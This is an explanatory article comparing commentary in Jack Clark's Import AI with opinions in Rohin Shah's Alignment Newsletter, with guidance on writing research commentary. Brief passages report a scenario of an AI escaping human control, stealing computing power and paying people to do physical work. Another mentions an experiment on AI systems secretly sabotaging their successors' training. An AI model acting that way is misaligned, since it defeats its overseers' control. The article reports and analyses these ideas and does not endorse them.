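# "Why this matters" notes in Jack Clark's Import AI, and how to write strategic commentary on AI research

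## The two newsletters and how their commentary began

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since August 2016, and *Import AI 480* came out in November 2026. A typical item describes one new paper, dataset or company announcement in a few paragraphs, then closes with a short passage labelled "Why this matters", in which Clark gives his view of what the work means for policy, safety or the direction of the field.

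The Alignment Newsletter did a similar job from 2018 to 2022 for the narrower field of AI alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah started it while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Many of its summaries came with an opinion, labeled with the name of the person who held it.

Readers of both newsletters get a paper's content and somebody's judgement of it, and they can usually tell the two apart. Clark took nearly three years to settle on a way to mark the difference.

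### Jack Clark and Import AI

On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark describes himself as formerly "the world's only neural network reporter", at Bloomberg, and before that the only distributed-systems reporter, at the technology news site The Register. He sent out the first issue of *Import AI* on 1 August 2016. Three weeks later, in issue 4, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director. He said the job was basically to explain AI to the world, including journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would keep up the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director and then left to help found Anthropic. He has therefore written nearly all of *Import AI* while working for an AI developer, which is relevant when a note concerns the industry.

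Anthropic recently made Clark its Head of Public Benefit, though his own About page still lists him as Head of Policy. In the new role he leads the Anthropic Institute, whose engineers, economists and social scientists report publicly on what the company learns about the effects of powerful AI. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026), a September piece for the US broadcaster NPR, also uses the new title.

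The About page also seems to be out of date on readership. Clark says there that 70,000 people read the newsletter each week, but the figure is more than 100,000 in *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. The ITU figure is probably more recent, since the biography includes the new job title.

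Clark says he writes to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people, which he calls the greatest challenge of the century. He thinks a few people know much more than everyone else about where the technology is going, and that if this gap closes, societies will build the institutions they need to stay stable. The theory is optimistic, since people can understand a problem and still fail to act on it, but it explains much about the notes. Clark is writing for people who will never read the paper and couldn't easily judge it if they did. Some of these readers make policy. Clark himself sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, and he was a founding member of the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects statistics on the field.

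### Rohin Shah and the Alignment Newsletter

Shah first wrote for a much smaller audience, his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already kept a list of new papers for himself, so he volunteered to do the whole job, and he added a quick summary of each paper and advice on when it was worth reading. He tested this format within the group for a little under two months.

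The first public issue followed on 9 April 2018. It went to two people, Shah and one tester, as he recalls in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019); the second issue went to 141. He mainly wanted to help technical safety researchers keep up with parts of the field outside their own specialty. He assumed that they shared his jargon and background intuitions, which he mostly left unexplained, and he was surprised that so many other people subscribed. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

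By September 2019, Shah's newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could take payment for the work, and a formal application process for new ones (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter*, 2019). Each entry names the person who summarised the paper, and the heading of the opinion below it names the person who wrote it, so readers can tell whose judgement they are reading even with that many contributors.

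The newsletter stopped appearing in 2022. After an issue in January, the next came out in July. In the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* version of that issue, number 172, Shah apologised for the gap and said he had been busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He meant to resume but would not promise a weekly schedule. Issue 173 followed on 21 July 2022 and is the last one on Shah's index page, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). Shah now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

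### Summary, opinion and note

Both newsletters practise distillation, which means rewriting research so that it takes less effort to understand and use than the original. Issue 173 has a good example, covering a study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind of how best to use a fixed amount of computing power to train a language model. A bigger model and more training text both require computing power, so increasing one leaves less for the other.

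Shah summarizes the answer as two power laws. For a compute budget *C*, the best number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) grows in proportion to *C*^*a*, and the best amount of training data in proportion to *C*^*b*. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so *a* + *b* must equal 1. An earlier study had estimated *a* at 0.74, which would mean that someone with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team got values between 0.46 and 0.50 by three different methods. If *a* is 0.5, someone with ten times the compute should use 3.2 times as much of both. A reader can plan a training run with this rule without opening the paper.

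All of this belongs to the summary, the part of an entry that reports what the researchers did and found. A reader can check a summary against the paper, and can sometimes find an error from the summary alone. Shah writes here that existing models are "significantly overtrained", when they were actually undertrained. Hoffmann's team tested their result by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, and was trained on four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests for the same training compute, because Gopher had been trained on too little data for its size.

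The opinion is the signed passage after the summary, in which the summariser assesses the work. In this one Shah asks how the result should change forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. He argues that people who extrapolate from recent progress should expect it sooner, because the same compute now produces more capability. Some other forecasters estimate how large a model would have to be by comparison with the brain, then work out how much compute it would take to train. Their date may move later, because a model of any given size turns out to need more compute than they had assumed. To judge whether Shah is right, a reader has to assess his reasoning, since checking the paper won't settle it.

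Clark's equivalent is the "Why this matters" note, a labelled passage that gives his view of the work's significance. In issue 479 he covered Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks in which a model loses out if it answers too slowly. He reported that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the tasks with the clock running, whereas models that reason at length got closer to 70% or 80% with the clock paused. His note is a single sentence, which calls the benchmark a good proxy for where AI agents will break and concludes that they can't yet be expected to do well at the kinds of work where scores are low. Even a note this short is strategic commentary, because it helps readers decide whether to give an agent a job that depends on timing, without assessing how clever the research is.

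### From asides to a label

Clark commented on research from the first issue of *Import AI* (Clark, 2016), but he did not yet put his comments under the label "Why this matters". That issue has seven short items, nearly all a single paragraph, with the commentary scattered through them. He was a little suspicious of layer normalization, a technique that promised both faster training and a better final result. Google had used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to cut the power consumption of its data centres, and Clark predicted that people would eventually use the same method to simulate and run systems like the power grid. In issue 4 he explained that a new DeepMind training technique was useful because researchers could run more experiments in the same time.

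By December 2017 most items had a headline, a teaser line between ellipses and small run-in labels such as "Results". In *Import AI* 72, Clark asks "Why does that matter?" exactly once, in an item about Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed specifically for neural networks. The first generation could only run models that had already been trained. The second could train them too, and Google could chain 64 of the new units into a "pod" with 11.5 petaflops of processing power, against 10.5 for the world's tenth-fastest supercomputer. (Clark concedes in a footnote that the supercomputer is the more general machine.)

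He answers the question with a forecast that companies will want to train larger and larger models and will also use neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs to find a good one. He expects this to produce better AI components but also a huge boom in demand for compute. In support, he cites Google's Jeff Dean, who said that architecture search alone can multiply the computation needed by 5 to 1,000. The passage comes in the middle of the item, before Google's own speed measurements, so the question serves as a transition within the explanation and does not yet introduce a closing judgment.

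Elsewhere in issue 72, the commentary has no marker. Near the end of an item on a commission's report to the US Congress about Chinese investment in AI, Clark remarks that a sensible country would respond by spending heavily on basic research, and that American politicians would more likely turn to aggressive policy measures without the extra money. A careful reader can tell that this is Clark's view and not the commission's, but only from the tone.

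The news site Axios was using a similar phrase at about this time. Nieman Lab (2018), which covers the news business, reported in January that Axios had built software for outside contributors to write in its "why this matters" style. This similarity does not show that Clark took his label from Axios.

In spring 2018 Clark was still using the "Why it matters" label sparingly, and he did not yet use it to mark the most important items or the ones he had the strongest views about. In *Import AI* 92, he attaches it to a compact face-recognition network and to a system that generates Super Mario levels. The issue's most important policy item, a House of Lords report of almost two hundred pages on a national AI strategy, has no such note. An item on researchers boycotting a new closed-access journal has none either, although Clark argues their side in the first person.

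By *Import AI 140*, a year later, Clark was putting "Why this matters" on every item he wrote himself. In one note, subtitled "surveillance, everywhere", he wishes that the makers of a dataset for tracking cars across a city had discussed how police and intelligence services might use it. The same issue has a guest section on AI policy by Matthew van der Merwe, who uses the older wording, "Why it matters", on one of his two items. The issue ends, as issues 72, 92 and 480 do, with "Tech Tales", a short science-fiction story by Clark with a list of its inspirations.

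| Issue | Date | Clark's own items | Items with the label | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 | 7 | 0 | none |
| 72 | December 2017 | 9 | 1 | "Why does that matter?" |
| 92 | Spring 2018 | 9 | 2 | "Why it matters" |
| 140 | April 2019 | 8 | 8 | "Why this matters", once with a subtitle |
| 480 | November 2026 | 4 | 4 | "Why this matters", three times with a subtitle |

These five issues are a sample from 480, so they date the change only roughly, between spring 2018 and April 2019. Clark could also have dropped the label for a while in the seven years after that without the sample showing it.

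Counting the "Why this matters" labels also doesn't give an exact count of Clark's opinions. The last item in issue 480 is about Core Automation, a startup that trained one model across two clusters of chips about 9,000 miles apart. Its "Why this matters" note contains only two quotations from the company, about shortages of power and land and the difficulty of joining scattered computers into one training run. Clark's own view, that newer startups are struggling to buy large blocks of compute in one place, appears two paragraphs earlier, in the middle of the summary.

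## How to write a "Why this matters" note

### The parts of an entry

*Import AI* entries follow a fairly fixed order, and a good note depends on the parts before it. An entry in issue 140, for example, covers TossingBot, a robot arm that Google researchers taught to throw objects into boxes. In the headline, Clark reports that Google's robots can throw things "correctly" at 500 objects an hour, which is enough for many readers to decide whether to read on. He then adds a one-line comment, set between ellipses, that factories may come to have "more in common with food fights than conveyor belts". This gives non-specialists some reason to care before the technical part begins.

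Clark then explains what the researchers did. The robot has one module to locate an object, one to predict whether a grip will hold, and one to choose where and how fast to let go. The throwing module starts from a hand-written physics formula and adds a learned correction for what the formula leaves out. When the bin is empty, the robot lifts the bottomless target boxes so that the objects slide back, and it can keep practising without human help. This is enough detail for a reader to start to guess whether the method would work elsewhere.

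The entry then reports that the robot landed 82.3% of its throws with a collection of more than 80 toy blocks, fake fruit and office objects, while people landed 80.1%, plus or minus about 10. Most readers don't know whether 82.3% is good for a throwing robot, so the human figure is the most useful number in the entry.

Clark gives his note only after this. He associates the researcher Rich Sutton with the argument that computing power is the main factor in AI research, and he calls TossingBot a counterexample because hand-written physics clearly helped it. He concedes that the robot also needed a lot of cheap computation to train in simulation. He then says that manufacturers would want a success rate of 99.9% or more, so the robot is some way from practical use. The entry ends with links to the paper and videos, where readers can check the summary.

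The label "Why this matters" marks the point after which readers can't check every claim against the paper. The 82.3% is in the paper, but the 99.9% isn't the researchers' finding and Clark gives no source for it, so a reader who doubts it would have to ask somebody who runs a factory.

The label doesn't fully separate report from judgement, because Clark also puts opinions in the rest of the entry. For example, he writes in the opening paragraph of the TossingBot item that the robot fails too often for practical deployment. The headline and gloss are more optimistic, so somebody who reads only those two lines without finishing the note will expect robots to be throwing goods around a warehouse quite soon.

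Glosses often contain a verdict. In *Import AI 467*, Clark covers an experiment in which researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review its attempts. The authors rejected both. In his gloss, Clark calls this "a somewhat bearish signal" on how soon AI systems will build better AI systems, and readers see that judgement before they learn what the experiment was. In a gloss in the previous issue, he writes that AI systems can't yet solve the hardest tasks on a programming benchmark, and adds "(good!)".

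It is worse when a commentator attributes their own opinion to someone else. In issue 479, Clark attributes to Realtime-Bench the prediction that "it'll be a while" before AI can play games or bid in online auctions for people. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how current models perform and doesn't forecast when they will improve, so the forecast is Clark's. A writer can avoid this by limiting the headline to what the paper supports, such as "Robot arm lands 82% of its throws, about as many as people do", and saving the forecast for the note.

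### Five kinds of note

Clark does not sort his notes. The classification below is this reference's own, and some notes fit more than one of its five kinds:

- a trend, where the result is a sign of a larger movement;
- a consequence for some group of people;
- a limit, where the result falls short of what some use would require;
- a scenario, where the result plays a part in an imagined future;
- the authors' own words, where the commentator lets them explain the significance.

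**Trend.** In issue 480, Clark reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The startup's system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Clark heads his note "we are in the singularity" and defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the advances.

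A trend note needs at least two dated measurements of the same thing, and this note has only one event. Clark's definition also compares the speed of discovery with the speed of understanding, but he gives no figure for how long mathematicians will need to understand the proof. He may well be right, but readers can't tell from this note. His own interest matters too. He makes clear in his summary that the system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, but he doesn't remind readers in this item that he co-founded the company. He is more open about this in issue 477, where he describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it.

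His note on ProgramBench in issue 478 is a better model. In this benchmark, AI systems must rebuild 200 programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Every model scored zero when the benchmark came out in May 2026, and by the autumn Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5% of the programs. Clark expects very high scores by the end of 2027. Readers can see the two results he is extrapolating from and can check the forecast later.

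**Consequence.** CityFlow, the car-tracking dataset in issue 140, contains 3.25 hours of video from 40 cameras at 10 intersections in a US city, with 666 labelled vehicles. Researchers can use it to train systems that recognise a car when it leaves one camera's view and enters another's. Clark expects such systems to make city traffic safer and more efficient, and also to help police and intelligence services.

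To be informative, this kind of note has to name the group and show how the result affects them. Clark names the agencies that would do the watching, but he says little about the people they would watch, and he gives no figure for how reliably the early systems follow a car between cameras. That figure matters because a tracker that loses most cars after two junctions can still count traffic but is poor at following a particular driver across a city.

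**Limit.** TossingBot is a good example because Clark gives both the current figure and the figure a user would need. The gap is larger than it looks in percentages. At 500 throws an hour, a robot with an 82.3% success rate misses almost 90 times an hour, while at 99.9% it would miss once every two hours. A limit note needs a threshold and some reason to believe it, and Clark's threshold would be more convincing if he had taken it from a manufacturer.

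**Scenario.** Meta's glove, which Clark covers in issue 480, is a less obvious subject for a note about AI takeover. *Tactus* (2026) describes a thin knitted glove that records how hard the fingertips press and where the hand is, even when an object hides the fingers from a camera. Meta's researchers want to record people handling things naturally and use the recordings to train robots. Clark imagines an AI that has escaped human control, runs on stolen computing power and pays people to wear such gloves, do physical jobs for it and supply it with data. He adds that he is not endorsing this future.

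The glove affects only the last step of the story. The AI must first escape, find computing power, acquire goals in the physical world and get money. An AI that had done all that could already hire people and watch them through their phone cameras. The glove would give it better data about touch, which is a real but modest addition. A scenario note is informative when the writer says which step the new result makes easier and by how much. Without that, readers may overestimate the danger from the result itself.

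A quotation can be the best way to state a paper's significance, but the commentator should then say whether they agree with it. Clark's note on Core Automation is all quotation. In it, the company says that most organisations are held back by the difficulty of turning "islands of compute" into a single training run. Core Automation is working on that problem, so it has an interest in persuading people that the problem is the important one.

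Clark does a little more of this in issue 140, after Stanford researchers set a record on the language benchmark GLUE. He quotes their belief that better training signals matter more than new model designs. He also notes that a system from Alibaba overtook theirs shortly afterwards, by 83.3 to 83.2.

### The questions Clark asks, and how he works

In the glove item, Clark also gives a rare piece of advice on method. He says he has begun to find it helpful to read papers while asking "how would an AI use this", and compares this with an older habit of asking how an intelligence agency would use a paper's insights. Both questions make the reader think about users the authors did not have in mind. The CityFlow note, written seven years earlier, reads like an answer to the question about intelligence agencies.

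The answer can also be that the paper hardly matters. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a Chinese dataset of 105,263 samples for spotting drones from other drones. He suspects that armed forces would find it "pretty irrelevant" compared with the data the war in Ukraine may be producing, though he says he is "speculating wildly". The question about AI can also apply to the newsletter itself. In issue 481, Clark covers an experiment on whether AI systems can secretly sabotage the training of their successors, then remarks that AI systems will read both the research and his write-up, and adjust their behaviour.

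Clark chooses some papers for reasons other than their importance. Issue 481 has an item on measuring cucumbers in greenhouses with cheap computers, which he included partly for its "accidental poetry" and partly because such papers give a grounded sense of applied AI. In his note, he makes the sensible point that automation depends on making AI cheap enough for small jobs. He also covers older papers, and the longest item in issue 480 is about a 2016 NASA study on starting an industry on the moon.

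Before he started Import AI, Clark spent two years at Bloomberg printing out AI papers and charting their results, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile. He noticed that computer vision, speech and game-playing, which looked like separate subjects, were improving along similar exponential curves. He also saw that nearly all the researchers used Nvidia's chips, and tried unsuccessfully to publish a story about it. No single paper would have shown him either pattern, so keeping similar charts might help someone who wants to write about trends.

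There is much less evidence about how many hours Clark reads now, or whether he uses AI to write. His newsletter's About page says it is "written by me". In *Import AI 435* (2025), he apologises for a short issue after the birth of a child and asks readers to picture him writing it on four hours of sleep. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that people will prefer media with a person at the front "even if they're making it using other means". He was talking about media in general, so this is not evidence about his own drafts.

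### A worked example: Realtime-Bench

Clark wrote a one-sentence limit note on Realtime-Bench, calling it "an effective proxy for where AI agents will break". He doesn't explain why the agents fail or what anyone should do about it. Writing a fuller note takes six steps.

**The finding.** Clark compares 36% in real time with 70% or even 80% with the clock paused, but these figures measure different things. The 36% is the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed in all three of its attempts. On any one attempt at the same setting, it completed 42% to 44%. The paused-clock figures are plain success rates, and they come from other models because Tang and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of that comparison. It is better to compare one model's results under both conditions. Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% in real time.

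The paper also compares the agents with people, though Clark may not have seen those results, since the participants were still playing on 2 November. People recruited online completed 72.0% of the games, and the best agent completed 31.7%. On the web tasks, such as buying a ticket before it sells out, people completed 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2%. So the phrase "very bad at low-latency tasks" in Clark's headline is fair for the games but misleading for the web tasks.

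**The mechanism.** A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and the auction or game carries on while it writes. Tang and colleagues isolate this effect with a simulated clock that charges a fixed time for each token. If a model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the delay is

Δ*t* = *n* / (*B* × *f*),

where *f* is the number of screenshots the model gets per second and *B* is the number of tokens it can write between screenshots. With *B* at 64 and *f* at 1, an answer of 200 tokens takes 3.1 seconds. That is soon enough for the five-second final call in one of the auctions, but about half a second too late for a turn in the game Snake.

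Speed makes a large difference to some models. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of the tasks at 64 tokens per second, 56% at 128, and 62% when generating tokens took no time. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 24%, 58%, and 60% under the same three conditions. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the doubled speed. Speed alone isn't enough. Jev 1.13 answered in about half a second on average but succeeded three times out of three on only 8% of the tasks.

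Some of the failures are bad decisions about time. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds checking its first move when it had only 10. An AI judge reviewed 2,326 failed attempts and attributed 41% of them to thinking too long, missing a change on the screen, or misjudging whether to act or wait.

**Who is affected.** The result matters to people who want an agent to bid, book or buy while others do the same, and to companies that sell such agents. It matters much less to people whose agents write code overnight.

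**What users might do differently.** Users could turn the reasoning down. On average over three real-time runs, six of the nine models with an adjustable setting did better with less reasoning, and the other three hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, because it succeeded in all three runs on 36% of tasks with more reasoning and on 30% with less. Users should try both settings several times on their own task, and hesitate before giving a web task back to a person with no practice at it.

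**How sure the writer is.** The effect of delay on Claude is too large to be chance, even with only 50 tasks worth two percentage points each. The human figures are less reliable because people made only five attempts at each task. The whole finding could also go out of date quickly if doubling a model's speed recovers most of what it loses to delay, as it did for Kimi K3.

**What would overturn it.** The claim is that agents fail because they run out of time, not because they lack the skill. Someone could test this tomorrow by running the best model, GPT-6 Astra, with the clock paused. If it still completed only about 42% of the tasks, the explanation would be wrong for that model.

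Put together, the steps give the following note, which is this reference's own and not Clark's:

> Why this matters – agents need testing in real time: AI agents fail many live tasks that they could complete with the clock paused. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of these tasks with the clock paused and 14% in real time. Anyone who wants an agent to bid or book for them should test it on the live task several times, with more and less reasoning. A person may not do better. People completed 7% of the web tasks, against 52% for GPT-6 Astra, though they did far better in the games. It is fairly certain that slowness caused Claude's lower score in real time, and faster models may soon close much of the gap. If GPT-6 Astra did no better with the clock paused, its failures would be due to a lack of skill rather than time.

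This version is about four times as long as Clark's, which is sometimes too long for a newsletter with four or five items a week. A writer with room for only two sentences should keep the comparison for Claude and the advice to test on the live task.

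## How the Alignment Newsletter's opinions work, and when to prefer them

### The format

Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from 2020, is fairly typical. It opens with a highlighted essay in which John Wentworth argues that the central problem of AI alignment is translating between human concepts and the possibly very different ones inside an AI system. The entry gives the title, the words "summarized by Rohin", and two paragraphs on the argument. Under the heading "Rohin's opinion", Rohin Shah says he likes this view but wouldn't call translation the central problem. If it were, he would rather give the AI an off switch, but he thinks off switches fail because the AI is optimising for something.

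Shah sorts the remaining entries by topic. One contributor, Zach, summarises a paper on training agents to imitate experts. In the opinion that follows, he calls the results promising but points out that the researchers didn't remove parts of their method to see which ones mattered (an ablation). Some entries have a summary and no opinion, and a few are only links.

Shah devoted issue 149, in 2021, to his editorial policy. Under that policy, a summary contains things the paper's authors would agree with, while an opinion contains things the summariser believes, whether or not the authors do. Shah often let the authors comment on both. Any commentator can apply this distinction one sentence at a time. Clark's remark that a throwing robot needs a 99.9% success rate would go in the opinion, and so would the forecasts he sometimes puts in headlines.

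A side effect of the rule is that a summary could make a paper look more careful than it was, because Shah usually left out claims that he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the paper. He also put some facts only in his opinions, such as the scores in issue 94 for the second-placed team (42.41 points) and the eighth-placed team (8.25) in a Minecraft competition.

Every entry also went into a public spreadsheet. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah asks readers to think of him as someone who maintains a giant spreadsheet of papers and incidentally emails out the changes each week. He suggests searching it before reading any new paper and using its categories to start a literature review. A script generated each email from the spreadsheet and reported an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary.

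### Why Shah thought opinions mattered

Shah called opinions "probably the key feature" of the newsletter. He thought many papers are written more to look impressive than to convey facts. Even honest authors write about ideas they believe are important, so they tend to be too positive about them. A researcher who didn't do the work can help less involved readers judge how much it matters.

He believed opinions had also contributed to the success of Import AI and of ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China. His one regret about the launch was not studying newsletters like Import AI more closely first. If he had, he might have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the beginning instead of a couple of months later.

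This is a good argument for getting an outside view, but outsiders have biases too, and Shah was not an outsider to his own papers. He worried about this and saw no easy solution. In issue 149 he summarises a paper he co-wrote, tells readers so, and gives no opinion, which seems like the right default.

A 2021 reader survey only partly supports Shah's claim that the opinions are the key feature. On a five-point scale, the 66 respondents rated ordinary summaries 4.27 on average and opinions 3.95. But judging by the names respondents gave, specialists were over-represented. They probably need the least help in judging a paper, and Shah's argument was about other readers.

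### What his choices cost

In 2021, Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An advertisement gives the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also conveys the key insights behind the results, with the jargon explained, so that readers can understand them without reading the paper. He had moved towards explanations over time.

Shah's entry on DeepMind's Chinchilla model contains both an advertisement and an explanation. The first paragraph is the advertisement, which gives the result but not the method. Shah then tells readers they can safely skip to the opinion, and begins the explanation. Telling readers what they can skip takes one sentence and would work in almost any newsletter.

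Explanations take up space, so Shah covered fewer papers in each issue and sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic. Survey respondents rated these long summaries lowest of all components, at 3.88, which surprised him because readers had praised them without being asked. Enthusiasts are probably the most likely to write in, so a survey is a better guide here than unsolicited praise.

By 2021 his views on alignment had settled, and he was choosing papers partly by how well they fitted those views. He warned that this had made the newsletter a worse overview of the field. He also wanted novelty and usually left out replications, so somebody who relied on the newsletter would seldom learn whether earlier findings had held up.

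Shah chose highlights by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading the paper. A very useful paper on the practical tricks of training models from human feedback could fail this test, because many researchers don't train models that way. He therefore told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. Someone awarding a grant, for example, should not conclude anything from a paper's absence from it.

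The most debatable choice was to avoid strong criticism of any particular piece of research. Shah gives his reasons in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*:

- His criticisms were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding. If he had a negative impression of a paper, he put the chance that talking to the authors would improve it at about 90%.
- The newsletter probably influenced a large share of the people thinking about AI safety, so an unfair attack could do a lot of damage.
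- He didn't want to alienate people.

He conceded that leaving out some of what he believed made him more likely to give a wrong impression, and that fields progress partly through disagreement. The second concern bothered him less because he could disagree elsewhere. He also produced a private edition for his colleagues at Berkeley, which kept the strong critiques he removed from the public one.

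The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Authors know things that aren't in the paper, but they also want to persuade the reviewer, and the newsletter included opinions because authors are biased. If a reviewer's impression improves after talking to them, the first impression may still have been right. The policy also makes mild opinions hard to interpret, because public readers, unlike Shah's colleagues, couldn't see whether he had held something back about a paper.

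### Hours, readers and silence

By April 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours, and two other writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, contributed two to five of those. Shah had spent 700–800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. He would have spent roughly half of that reading and summarising papers anyway, and the other 300–400 hours were about as much as he had put into two of his research projects combined.

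The audience almost tripled over the next two years without any publicity, but a smaller share opened each email or clicked the links.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | about 4% |

Shah wasn't too worried. He expected some subscribers to lose interest over time, and without publicity there were fewer new ones to offset them. Each issue also had fewer items to click on, and the longer summaries gave people less reason to open the original paper. These explanations are plausible, but he didn't test them. The rates work out to about 90 to 130 clicks per issue in 2019 and about 100 in 2021, so the extra subscribers brought hardly any extra traffic to the papers. Click rates can't be used to tell whether this is a success or a failure for a newsletter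 that explains papers.

Comments were no more help. In 2019 Shah received one about the newsletter's content every three or four weeks, not counting those from a colleague he talked to often. His index page on LessWrong, a forum where he reposted the newsletter, shows no comments on 34 of the first 52 issues. He considered several explanations, including that people used the newsletter only to find papers, or that they already believed what he told them. He thought it most likely that he told people things they hadn't known but agreed with at once, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way. One reader said he felt less urgency to correct anything because the newsletter had no strong negative opinions.

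In 2019, Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worth the time, mainly because people in the field kept thanking him for it. But he thought there was a non-negligible chance he would change his mind if he understood what they were getting from it. He was just as uncertain two years later. The survey helped a little, because the benefit respondents mentioned most often was keeping up with the field, his original aim.

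### Information cascades

The only possible harm Shah took seriously was an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people see others hold it, and their agreement is mistaken for independent evidence. He thought nearly everyone in AI safety read the newsletter, so they might all pick up the same belief from it and then become too confident because their colleagues believed it too.

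Overall he wasn't very worried. The newsletter contained so much that he doubted any single idea would stick with everyone, except perhaps the big ideas he repeated often. His main example was his general opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligent machines. But many researchers still favoured that approach after a year of the newsletter.

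A reader added that the format gave some protection, because everyone could see that an opinion was separate from the paper. Shah replied that people can see this about journalism too, and still agree with it uncritically. He found it more reassuring that researchers in this field know about cascades and watch for them. The same reader proposed that two contributors sometimes write different opinions on one paper, to show readers that informed people disagree.

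Shah's reassurance was probably less true by 2021. It relied on the variety of the content, and he was now covering fewer papers, chosen partly because they fitted his own views. Most of his contributors had also stopped writing or wrote only occasionally, so nearly all the opinions were his. A commentator who gains readers while becoming more selective should worry about cascades more than Shah did in 2019.

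### One paper in both newsletters

Both newsletters covered the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) posted on 29 March. Clark (2022) wrote three short paragraphs about it a week later in *Import AI 290*. Shah's entry came out in July, after a half-year break in his newsletter.

**What each explains.** Clark reports the main result and the sizes of the two models compared. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. He also mentions that a smaller model is cheaper to adapt and run.

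A developer could learn from this to use more data, but not how much more. Shah gives the rule, which is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, and explains how the researchers found it by training over 400 models. In the method Shah likes best, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes, each on as much data as the budget allowed. A model that is too small learns too little from its data, and one that is too large sees too little data, so the error plotted against size forms a rough U. They fitted a parabola to the points and took the size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. They then repeated this for other budgets and fitted a curve through the best sizes to get the rule.

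Clark's note, here headed "What this means", is about the industry. He predicts that the finding "will change how most developers of large-scale models approach training", then quotes the researchers on the need for larger, high-quality datasets. Someone in government or business could use the note without knowing what a parameter is.

Shah writes for people who forecast when very powerful AI will arrive. He doesn't give the arithmetic behind his point that forecasters who start from the size of the brain may have to expect it later, but it follows from his formula. If the best number of parameters *N* grows with compute *C* as *C*^*a*, the compute needed to train a model of a given size grows as

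*C* ∝ *N*^(1/*a*).

A model ten times larger needs about 22 times the compute under the earlier estimate of *a* = 0.74, but 100 times with *a* = 0.5. A forecaster who is sure how big the model must be should therefore expect to wait longer for enough compute. Shah then asks whether the forecaster should also lower the required size, and he leans towards no but says "maybe".

Readers can check Clark's prediction by comparing how much data developers used before and after the paper, but they have to supply a date and decide what counts as a change, because he does neither. Shah's claim is about how people should revise their forecasts, so no event would show whether he was right. Readers can still check the arithmetic and argue with the assumptions.

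One reader had moved his own forecast earlier, because the new rule implied that human brains are undertrained on text for their size. An AI with far fewer parameters than the brain might then match a person if it had enough data. Shah called this another reasonable way to update. His main counterargument was that brains may learn more efficiently than artificial networks, in which case the rule wouldn't apply to them. He added, in the reader's favour, that extra data may have been harder to evolve than extra brain, since an animal with a childhood twice as long is more likely to die before it reproduces.

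The same reader also caught Shah's slip of "overtrained" for "undertrained". Another reader tried to defend the word, but Shah corrected the online text.

Neither writer was a neutral outsider. Shah worked at DeepMind, whose paper it was, and Clark at a competitor.

### Which format to use

Clark's format is better for people who need to know quickly that something has changed and won't use the method themselves. Policy advisers who read his entry in April 2022 learned that developers would soon want much more text, which was probably all they needed to know. Shah's entry would have arrived months later and been mostly about exponents.

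Researchers who plan to build on a result should prefer Shah's format, because they need to know how it was reached and where a well-informed colleague has doubts. The format is also better for students. One second-year undergraduate told Shah that she was gradually building up her knowledge by looking up whatever she didn't understand in his summaries. The spreadsheet is still useful for literature reviews, but only covers work up to 2022.

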